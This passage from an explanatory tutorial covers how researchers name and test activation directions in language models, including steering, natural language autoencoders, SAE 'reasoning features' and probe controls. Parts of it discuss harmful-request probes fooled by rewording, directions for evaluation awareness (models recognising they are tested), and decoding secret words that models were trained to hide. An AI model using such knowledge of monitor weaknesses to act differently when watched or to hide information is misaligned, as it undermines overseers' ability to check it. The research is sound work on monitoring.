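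They also removed readable features while the model ran. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than removing a similar-sized feature without readable tokens did. The lens gives good evidence about a feature's direct effect on the next word, but it misses effects that pass through later layers, such as changing which earlier tokens the attention heads draw on. If the lens lists "Wait" for a feature, that feature may be part of how the model reconsiders an answer, or it may only make that word more likely.

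### Describing what steering does

Researchers can name a direction by adding it to the activations and describing how the answers change, instead of looking at when it is active. Hiramatsu and colleagues did this with ten general instructions per direction. A judge model compared the steered answers with the ordinary ones and proposed a name. Another judge then scored from 0 to 2 how well the name fitted steered answers to 128 new instructions. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept directions with relevant names and an average score above 1.

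The resulting names, such as "Frequent use of the word 'patients'" and "Claims the request is illegal or prohibited", are often more specific than a researcher would have guessed. The approach can also correct a label chosen in advance. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the "unsafe" difference-of-means direction mostly produced text about cyberattacks, rather than harmful content in general as expected.

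A name obtained from steering supports the claim that the direction can control the named behaviour at the strength tested, but it doesn't show when the direction is active in the unaltered model. The name also may not cover every effect of steering. For example, one of the directions that Hiramatsu and colleagues named for cell-signalling terms also caused some "repetitive gibberish text".

### Natural language autoencoders

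A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of numbers with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One adapted copy of the model under study, the verbaliser, turns a single activation into a short description. A second adapted copy, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone.

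The verbaliser and the reconstructor both first learn from Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation more accurately. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery. This fraction rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8.

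Researchers edited descriptions and turned the change into a steering vector. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and editing related words in the description altered the rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the reconstructor can turn text into effective directions, but not that every statement in the original description was true.

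Most of the claims in an NLA's description may be unsupported. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs released by Anthropic. A judge model given their descriptions picked the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. But the text read by the model whose activations were described contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the NLA. For a sentence about the real name of the singer Jonn Hart, one NLA correctly described the theme but invented several names. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model's internal processing, which this test did not measure.

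Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three open models and reached a fraction of about 0.75, close to the figure for the released NLAs. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful but also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction makes individual claims more reliable.

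A false description can still identify the right activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case in which the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false. The reconstruction score is also an average over all variation, so a description could leave out a behaviour that accounts for 1% of the variance and hardly affect the score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became worse at revealing mathematical methods and the historical period of a text, while reconstruction kept improving. Using a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones made the descriptions more accurate when limited to a short final phase, but made them vague when applied throughout training.

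NLAs describe single activations, so naming a direction requires a further step. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to differences between activations, and the descriptions revealed the secret word in most of the models they had trained to hide one. But when they combined activations to form analogies, the descriptions usually named the result and rarely the subtracted word. An NLA might therefore describe only the hedged end of a "hedged minus confident" direction, so a researcher should also test "confident minus hedged".

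### ReasonScore

Galichin and colleagues could not inspect all 65,536 features by hand, so they devised a score to find the ones involved in reasoning. They first compared solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often, removed those common in ordinary books, and chose ten that seemed to signal reasoning. They were looking for words that express uncertainty ("perhaps"), exploration ("alternatively") and reflection ("however").

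For each feature i, they then calculated

ReasonScoreᵢ = Nᵢ · Hᵢ^0.7 − Eᵢ

Nᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before a word to three after it. Eᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all. For example, a feature with 2% of the activity near the words and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.015 if it responds equally to all ten words, about 0.004 if it responds equally to two, and −0.005 if it responds to only one.

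The researchers kept the top 200 features (0.3%) and examined them by hand. They judged 46 to be reasoning features because each reliably accompanied a relevant concept, appeared in varied tasks and promoted understandable words. They sorted these into uncertainty, exploration and reflection. GPT-4o described the effects of steering instead, and used different categories for the same features, such as "Numerical Accuracy, Validation" and "Reasoning Depth, Thoroughness".

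Steering with some of these features improved results on difficult tests:

| Steering | AIME-2024 (competition maths) | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 |
| Feature 4395 | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 |
| Feature 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 |

The largest gains on AIME-2024 (13.4 points) and MATH-500 (2.2 points) and the largest increase in reasoning trace length (20.5%) came from three different features. Feature 61104, labelled "uncertainty", produced the AIME-2024 gain with slightly shorter traces, so longer reasoning does not explain that gain.

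The gains are also uncertain. AIME-2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 13.4 points is four more correct answers. Galichin and colleagues used MATH-500 to choose both the steering strength and the nine best of the 46 features, so the result on that test is probably too high. In the first round, only those nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, and eight of the others reduced it by up to four points.

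A feature can get a high ReasonScore only if it is active near the words that the researchers chose as signs of uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Its strongest examples will therefore tend to contain those words, and a person who reads them will naturally think of those names. The match between the names and the examples comes partly from the selection, so it isn't independent evidence that the features represent reasoning. A feature that represents only hesitant wording would get a high score just as easily, and later researchers have tested this possibility directly.

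Evidence that doesn't follow from how the features were selected is more informative. None of the 46 features had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text. After the SAE was trained further on the base model's activations for reasoning texts, 4% had a match, compared with 51–60% once the reasoning model was used as well. This is evidence that the features don't simply respond to the words, because the base model had processed the same texts. But the researchers acknowledge that their matching rule could miss a feature whose direction had only rotated when the model learned to reason.

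### RISE

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RISE, a method meant to find directions without choosing labels in advance. The team split the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model into steps and recorded one activation at the break after each step. They then trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activations from 500 maths problems.

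The researchers found the features without labels, then used labels from GPT-5 to name them. GPT-5 classified each step as reflection, backtracking or "other", and the researchers identified the features most active on each type. They averaged the features specific to reflection into one vector. Removing the activations' component along this vector reduced the number of reflection steps on AIME-2025 from 90.5 to 73.6, and doubling the component increased it to 131.0. (The formula printed beside these counts has the opposite sign, but the paper's worked example confirms this reading.) The vector had similar effects on science and logic questions. These results support the claim that the vector can be used to control how often the model produces steps that look like reflection.

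RISE also includes a search for "confidence" that needs no labelled steps. Zhang and colleagues looked for the combination of features that most reduced the entropy of the model's next-token predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Steering with the discovered features cut reflection steps on AIME-2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem.

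Low entropy means that the model's next word is predictable, which is different from the model being confident in its answer. The researchers also worked at the last layer, where a direction can change the next word directly. After steering, "Wait" and "Alternatively" became less common at the start of a step, and numbers became more common. The label "makes the next word more predictable and 'Wait' less common" describes these findings better than "confidence". Even the sign of the label is unclear, because "positive" steering with the confidence vector increased reflection in the tests on science and logic questions, and "negative" steering reduced it.

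### Choosing among thousands of features

When researchers search through many features, some will appear to fit a label by chance. If none of 65,536 features were related to uncertainty, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about 3,300 apparent discoveries. ReasonScore has a related problem. Its cut-off always keeps the top 0.3% of features, so ten colour words would also have produced about 200 "colour features". Researchers could check for chance matches by repeating the search with random words of similar frequency, and by selecting features on half of the texts and testing them on the other half.

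Knockoffs are a more formal remedy. Enkhbayar (2025) applied them to SAE features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. The method creates an artificial copy of every feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the label. A single classifier then receives all the originals and copies, and each feature gets the score

Wⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

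A useless feature is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the method uses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

If 40 features score above t and 3 score below −t, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%.

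Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With q set to 10%, 129 features passed as related to positive or negative sentiment. The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the real features. Enkhbayar modelled the features with a normal distribution, a rough approximation because their values are often exactly zero. The other 383 features, which Enkhbayar suggests are noise, could also be related to sentiment, because the test may have been too weak to detect their contribution.

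Knockoffs also don't determine what to name a feature. A feature that passes is associated with the sentiment label beyond what the other features explain, but it might respond to praise, exclamation marks or the names of popular actors.

### Phrasing a provisional name

A provisional name should describe the observation that led to it, without adding an explanation.

| Observation | Supported name | Name that goes too far |
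|---|---|---|
| The strongest activations fall on hesitant passages in maths solutions. | "Active on hesitant wording in maths" | "Uncertainty" |
| The logit lens lists "Wait" and its variants. | "Promotes 'Wait'" | "Backtracking" |
| Steering makes answers call requests illegal. | "Adds claims of illegality" | "Awareness of harm" |
| Adding the direction lowers next-token entropy. | "Makes the next word more predictable" | "Confidence" |

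The name should come with the model, layer and feature number, the texts used, the direction of the effect, and the number of features searched. For example, a researcher could describe feature 61104 as "active on hesitant wording in maths and science reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19; selected from 65,536 features using ten reasoning words". A chart can use a shorter form such as "hesitant wording", which still limits the claim to wording. The researcher can broaden the name as new evidence comes in, for example by dropping "in maths and science reasoning" if the feature also responds to hesitant passages in letters and news reports. Replacing "hesitant wording" with "uncertainty" would require evidence that the feature is active when the model is unsure but writes confidently.

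## Testing whether the direction tracks the behaviour or its surface signs

Before replacing a provisional name such as "hesitant wording" with "uncertainty", a researcher has to show that the projection onto the direction tracks the model's uncertainty even when the topic, prompts and wording change. Each test below rules out a different explanation for why the direction separates the two groups in the contrast set.

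### New items and new domains

The direction should still separate the two groups on examples not used to build it or to choose its layer. Related examples have to be either all in the test set or all outside it. If the hedged answer to a question was used to build the direction, the confident answer to the same question should not appear in the test.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports a direction that passes a demanding version of this test. The researchers built it from isolated words and tested it on other words inside Wikipedia sentences. At an early layer of Llama 2-7B, the AUROC was 0.91 in sentences, compared with 0.94 for isolated words. The direction did much worse in sentences at deeper layers, so a direction that passes at one layer may fail at another.

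A label also needs testing on other datasets, because new items from the same dataset share its typical phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new requests from the same datasets. But when they trained a probe for Llama-3.1-70B on one set of harmful questions and tested it on another, HarmBench, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5%. The probe still correctly classified 94.6% of the harmless requests in a new dataset, because it classified nearly everything as harmless. Reporting accuracy separately for harmful and harmless requests exposes this kind of failure.

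Accuracy may drop because the direction is wrong, or because the new texts shifted all the projections so that the old cut-off no longer fits. AUROC distinguishes the two because it does not depend on a cut-off, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy here. Their later experiments, which change the wording of the requests, give stronger evidence that the probes had learned the wrong thing.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) also found that probes for language learners' proficiency did not carry over to unseen collections of texts. But probes can carry over to new data. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict three things about a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or similar processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making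 a booking. The 920 test requests included 400 from new domains and 200 from new benchmarks. In four models, the probes got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests.

### New prompts for the same concept

Prompt wording also affects the direction, as Braun's comparison of seven prompt formats showed. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much wording affects the direction for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

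Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël placed the same tasks after both prompts, recorded the activations and took the difference between the two prompts' mean activations as the direction. A model's score is the distance between the direction's AUROC and 0.5 at the best layer, measured on 400 separate texts labelled "testing" or "deployment". Earlier researchers had used this score to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

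Whether the direction tracked the behaviour or its surface signs depended on the prompts. The table shows three directions for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three use the same evaluation prompt, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors, and differ only in the prompt for ordinary use.

| Prompt for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
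|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering an app's users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The first prompt would lead a researcher to conclude that awareness grows with size, and the third that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

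A correlation based on four models could easily be noise, so Noël recomputed the slopes on separate halves of the 400 texts. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, so each pair of prompts produces a fairly stable trend of its own. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo-2. Two published studies had reported trends in opposite directions, and both of their correlations fall within the range Noël found, which suggests that the range isn't just a result of Noël writing unusually varied prompts.

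The directions also varied with the prompts used to build them. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts, but different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For directions built from different pairs of prompts, it was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who checked the direction only by changing the tasks would have thought it almost perfectly reliable.

A cosine of 0.37 is still far higher than expected for unrelated directions. Noël estimates that 27% of the variation in the directions is common to all the prompts, while 40% is specific to the evaluation prompt and 32% to the prompt for ordinary use. The common part might represent evaluation awareness or something else that the evaluation prompts share, such as talk of supervisors and scores. Averaging the 36 directions would reduce the parts specific to each prompt, but the average would still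 need to be tested separately.

### Why varying prompts helps more than adding items

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on how one chooses to measure. Suppose several examiners mark pupils' answers to several questions. If one examiner is stricter than the others with every pupil, the pupils' ranking stays the same. If the examiners disagree about which pupils are better, the ranking depends on who marks them. Adding examiners solves this problem, but giving the same examiner more questions to mark doesn't.

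Here the models are the pupils, the prompt pairs are the examiners and the test texts are the questions. For k prompt pairs and n sets of texts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance due to real differences between models. P is the variance due to different prompts favouring different models, I is the corresponding variance for texts, and R is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would be the same with any other prompts and texts of the same kind.

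Suppose M = 1, P = 9, I = 1 and R = 1. With one prompt pair and one set of texts, the reliability is 1/12, or 0.08. Using 100 sets of texts with the same prompts raises it only to 0.10, because adding texts does not reduce P. Ten prompt pairs with ten sets of texts require the same number of measurements but give a reliability of 0.50.

For the Qwen2.5 models, P was 13.4 times as large as I. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance, and the reliability with one prompt pair was 0.018. Unlimited texts would have raised the reliability to only 0.021, compared with 0.541 for unlimited prompts. Noël estimates that reaching 0.80, a conventional standard, would take about nine prompt pairs if models differ as much as published scores suggest. That is the optimistic estimate, and treating the two kinds of prompt separately gives a requirement of 56 evaluation prompts.

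The 0.8% figure comes from only four models, and the share was higher in Qwen3 (3.2%) and OLMo-2 (13.1%). Even a perfect measure would give a small share if the models hardly differed in awareness. The result therefore counts strongly against comparing models with a single prompt pair, but it doesn't show that a direction fails to track evaluation awareness within one model. The cosine of 0.37 is more relevant to labelling a single model's direction. Researchers should rebuild the direction from several independently written prompts before collecting more examples for the first one.

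### A classifier that sees only the text

Another check is to train a simple classifier on only the words of the same texts. If it separates the groups as well as the direction does, the test cannot show that the direction represents anything beyond wording.

Wang and colleagues classified requests with naive Bayes, which counts how often words and short phrases occur in each group. Its accuracy on new requests from the same datasets ranged from 84% to 100%, and usually exceeded 95%. In Noël's 400 test texts, a classifier using 725 word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993. Most of the "testing" examples were multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples were real requests from users, so words such as "choices" and "write" distinguished the two groups.

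These results show that the test sets cannot distinguish a probe that relies on wording from one that doesn't, but they do not prove that the probes relied on the same words. The next step depends on the label. A word classifier should be able to detect "hedging", which consists of words, but not a model's uncertainty when the model states guesses and well-known facts in the same plain style.

One remedy is to write test texts that mislead the word classifier. Choo and colleagues collected 220 requests with deceptive cues. In one, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model should look up live data, although the answer is in the request. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. The comparison included a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, so the probes outperformed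 more than just word-counting methods.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) combined several checks in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They trained probes for features of stories about blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally. For the stories they had written themselves, they trained on seven types of scenario and tested on the eighth, repeating this for each type. They also compared the probes with a text-only classifier, probes trained on shuffled labels and probes given a random 64-number summary of the activations. The original probes beat the text-only classifier at most layers in the three larger models but did not do so consistently in the two smaller ones, which makes labels for the smaller models harder to defend.

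Researchers who subtract the text classifier's score from the probe's and treat the difference as evidence for the label should include the uncertainty in both scores. In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026) developed a correction of this kind for detecting whether a model has seen test questions during training. The correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance scores used to judge the result. Including this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

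In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use regression to predict activations from known properties of the text, once with all the properties and once with each property left out. If leaving one out increases the prediction error, that property contributes something the others do not. They found that grammar and word identity each contribute separately, even though the two are closely related. The same regression could include hedging words and an independent measure of uncertainty. If leaving out the uncertainty measure did not increase the error, there would be little reason to label the direction "uncertainty".

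### Shuffled labels

A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to learn almost any task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this flexibility with a control task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

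| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random labels. The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo because it could learn random labels almost as well.

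A control for shortcuts needs a pattern that the probe could exploit. If a researcher instead shuffles the labels of whole texts and tests the probe on new texts, the expected AUROC is 0.5, because the random labels of the old texts don't help the probe classify the new ones. Shuffling can reveal mistakes such as duplicated texts, but it doesn't test for any particular shortcut.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes rely on position in a reasoning trace. In one control, all activations from the same position share a random label, so a probe can succeed by recognising the position. In another, the researchers shuffle the real labels only among activations from the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of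 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so position alone does not explain their success. The same control would suit a "backtracking" direction, since models tend to backtrack later in a trace.

Selectivity depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs too much from real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, which rewards pure memorisation. Selectivity scores are therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same model and task.

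For a difference of means, the equivalent test is to swap the two sides of randomly chosen pairs and compute the direction again. Noël did this with another researcher's contrast set for evaluation awareness. The resulting directions should contain no consistent information about evaluation, yet their scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones. One reason is that the score takes the best layer and ignores the sign, so it would be above zero by chance alone. The other is that the test texts differ so much in format that even an arbitrary direction partly separates them, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer. A published score should therefore come with the score of a shuffled direction, calculated the same way.

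### Separating the cue from the behaviour

The most direct test varies the behaviour and its surface cues independently. For an "uncertainty" direction, this requires four kinds of answers. The projections in this example are invented:

| | With hedging words | Without hedging words |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure | 6 | 3 |
| The model is sure | 5 | 2 |

A typical contrast set compares unsure, hedged answers with sure, plain ones. Their projections differ by 4 (6 − 2), but three-quarters of that difference comes from the wording. Hedging words raise the projection by 3 whether or not the model is unsure, while uncertainty raises it by only 1 with either wording. The difference is therefore weaker evidence for the label "uncertainty" than it first appears.

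Wang and colleagues tested how probes for harmful requests respond to both words and phrasing. They asked GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the new requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The meaning had stayed the same, so the probes must have responded to the phrasing. The probes also misclassified as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions with violent words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

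The opposite test keeps the behaviour and removes the surface cue. For "uncertainty", the researcher could use answers written without hedging, to questions that the model tends to get wrong. A direction that fails this test may still detect hedging well.

### A test of 'reasoning features'

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied both tests to SAE features. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

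- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it is not active on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

The researchers compared reasoning texts from two datasets with ordinary web text, in passages of up to 64 tokens. They took each feature's highest activation in a passage and ranked the features by Cohen's d, keeping the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which covered six models, several layers, the two reasoning datasets and two alternative ways of ranking the features. (In one configuration, only 78 features qualified.)

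They then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start of a passage, compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and classified each feature by its largest response. The shares below are for the 14 main configurations.

| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Average share | Range |
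|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

The first three classes together contain 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the configuration. In the other eight configurations, they contain 43% to 96%.

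A second test covered the context-dependent features. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received the texts and tokens that activated a feature most and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature, and reworded strongly activating texts so that they should not. A non-reasoning text succeeded if it reached at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a reworded text succeeded if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping after three successes of each kind.

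None of the 248 features that the researchers tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any in the 126 further tests. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a passage in which a narrator divided four bananas between two friends, using phrases such as "I should". It was not active when the same calculation appeared without the first-person narration, but it was active when a narrator worked out how to assemble a bookshelf. In Gemini's interpretation, the feature detects a narrator announcing the next steps.

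### Why a sparse autoencoder may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for these results. They model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that accompanies all reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and is spread at random over m other directions (k − 1 in the paper's notation). The total variance of g is 1, so each of these directions typically carries only b/√m.

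The sparsity penalty λ makes the SAE reduce every feature strength by λ/2 and set any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose that a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the reduction is 0.25. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared size. If the varied content has four directions, each typically has a strength of 0.5, and about 42% of their combined squared size remains. With 100 directions, the typical strength is 0.1, so nearly all of them fall below the cut-off and about 0.2% of their combined squared size remains.

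The theorem gives an upper limit on the share that survives:

share ≤ √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

With 100 directions, u is 2.5 and the limit is 1.4%. The limit falls roughly exponentially as the number of directions grows, but the cue is unaffected. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

The theorem assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning has in common. If reasoning also had a stable direction of its own, the SAE would retain it as easily as the cue. The theorem explains how an SAE can miss reasoning that has no single direction, but it cannot show that reasoning lacks one. Under the same assumption, a difference of means would also miss the reasoning, because the varied content averages to zero and leaves only the cue. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's model as a simplified motivation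 for their experiments, and it takes the SAE's directions as given without describing how training finds them.

### How much the result shows

The evidence from inserting tokens is strongest for the 44% of features with a large response and weaker for the 18% with a small one, because a real reasoning feature might also respond slightly to "therefore". Chance is a smaller concern, because with 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero, and even the best of eight methods would rarely reach that by luck.

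A significant response to inserted tokens can still fall well short of the response to real reasoning. In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. The inserted tokens produced some very high activations but did not reproduce the typical response to reasoning. Of the main configurations, this one had the fewest token-driven features, so others may show a closer match.

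The second test is strict because Gemini gets up to 50 attempts of each kind and needs only three successes. A feature that handled 94% of the reworded texts correctly would still produce about three failures in 50. But for three-quarters of the 153 features whose round counts Ma and colleagues report, Gemini needed at most two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. Gemini therefore found failures easily for most of these features, but it wrote the texts to cause failures, so the result doesn't show how often the features fail on ordinary text.

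Some of the counterexamples are also debatable, since someone who works out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf is arguably reasoning. The reworded texts are better evidence, because they contain the same calculation as the originals but the feature barely activates on them.

The biggest gap is that Ma and colleagues do not report a positive control, in which they run the protocol on a feature whose label everyone accepts. For example, they could have tested a feature for medical topics by having Gemini try to write medical texts that leave it inactive. If well-established features also failed, a score of 0 out of 248 would be better evidence about the protocol than about reasoning. If they passed, the result would be much more convincing.

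The passages also came from datasets, so the experiment tested how the features respond when a model reads reasoning, which may differ from how they respond when it solves a problem itself. One of the SAEs came from Galichin and colleagues, who had trained it on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. But Ma and colleagues chose its features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so they did not directly test the 46 features that Galichin's team had named.

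Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing reasoning with other text. A feature could respond to both a surface cue and some aspect of reasoning, and the model could spread reasoning across many features or represent it nonlinearly. Still, the study gives good reason not to label a feature "reasoning" when the only evidence is that it is more active on reasoning text.

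### A procedure for testing the label

Researchers should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results, and run the same tests on at least one direction whose label is not in doubt. The table shows the procedure applied to a direction provisionally called "uncertainty".

| Test | Result that counts against the label | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| New items | The groups no longer separate. | Drop it. |
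| New domains | The direction works only on maths. | Add "in maths". |
| About ten independently written prompt pairs | The directions differ widely. | Name the prompts used, or average the directions and start again. |
| Text-only classifier | It separates the groups equally well. | Use "hedged text" until a harder test set is available. |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffled directions score about as high. | Drop it. |
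| Hedging words when the model is sure | The projection rises. | Include "hedging words" in the name. |
| Plain wording when the model is unsure | The projection stays low. | Remove "uncertainty". |

The results of the last two tests need to be interpreted together. If the projection rises with hedging words alone and stays low for plainly worded guesses, the direction tracks hedging. If it rises in both cases, the direction tracks a mixture of hedging and uncertainty, and the size of each effect should be reported beside the name. If it rises only when the model is both unsure and hedging, "openly expressed uncertainty" is a better name. A direction that passes every test can be called "uncertainty" for the model, layer and kinds of text tested.

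## Testing the label by steering

A direction that passes every tracking test may still fail to control the labelled behaviour. To support the claim that it does control the behaviour, a researcher has to show that steering along it changes that behaviour more than steering by the same amount along other directions does.

### Choosing an outcome

For an "uncertainty" direction built from hedged and confident answers, counting hedges in the steered answers would be a weak test of the label. A better test would measure behaviour that an unsure model should show but that was not in the contrast set, such as looking up a fact or declining to bet on an answer.

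Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, show how much the choice of outcome matters. They built "risk-taking" directions in nine ways and tested them in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four outcomes. Two are choices. In the Columbia Card Task, the model outputs how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over, given the number of loss cards, the gain from each safe card and the penalty for a loss. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it outputs how many times it would pump up a balloon that earns money with every pump but may burst and lose it all. The other two are questionnaires. The BFI-44 has 44 statements about personality, none of them about risk. In DOSPERT, the model rates how likely it would be to do each of 30 risky things.

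The researchers read the answers from the model's token probabilities. If k is the number of cards, the score for the card task is

score = log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16)

A model that assigns a 30% probability to turning over more than half the cards scores log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. This log-odds score needs no judge and has no sampling noise, but it measures a single stated choice, which may not predict how the model would act over a long task.

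The nine methods draw on four sources. Two use instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Two use the model's own choices, for example by comparing its activations on boards where it would turn over many cards with its activations on boards where it would turn over few. Three use descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as someone who seeks thrills, and two use general personality profiles that don't mention risk.

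### Steering both ways at several strengths

A researcher should subtract the direction as well as add it. If hedging rises from 20% to 35% either way, the model probably hedges more whenever something disturbs its activations. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore measure the swing, the score with the direction added minus the score with it subtracted, which is zero in this example.

Directions also need a common unit of strength. Kocielnik and colleagues use

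h' = h + ασv

where σ is the standard deviation of ordinary activations' projections onto v. With α = 1, they push the activations by one standard deviation of their normal variation along that direction. This unit can make a comparison unfair. If σ is 2 for the labelled direction and 0.5 for a random one, the same α gives the labelled direction a push four times as long. Kocielnik and colleagues describe their random directions as matched in length, and anyone who uses this unit should report the lengths too.

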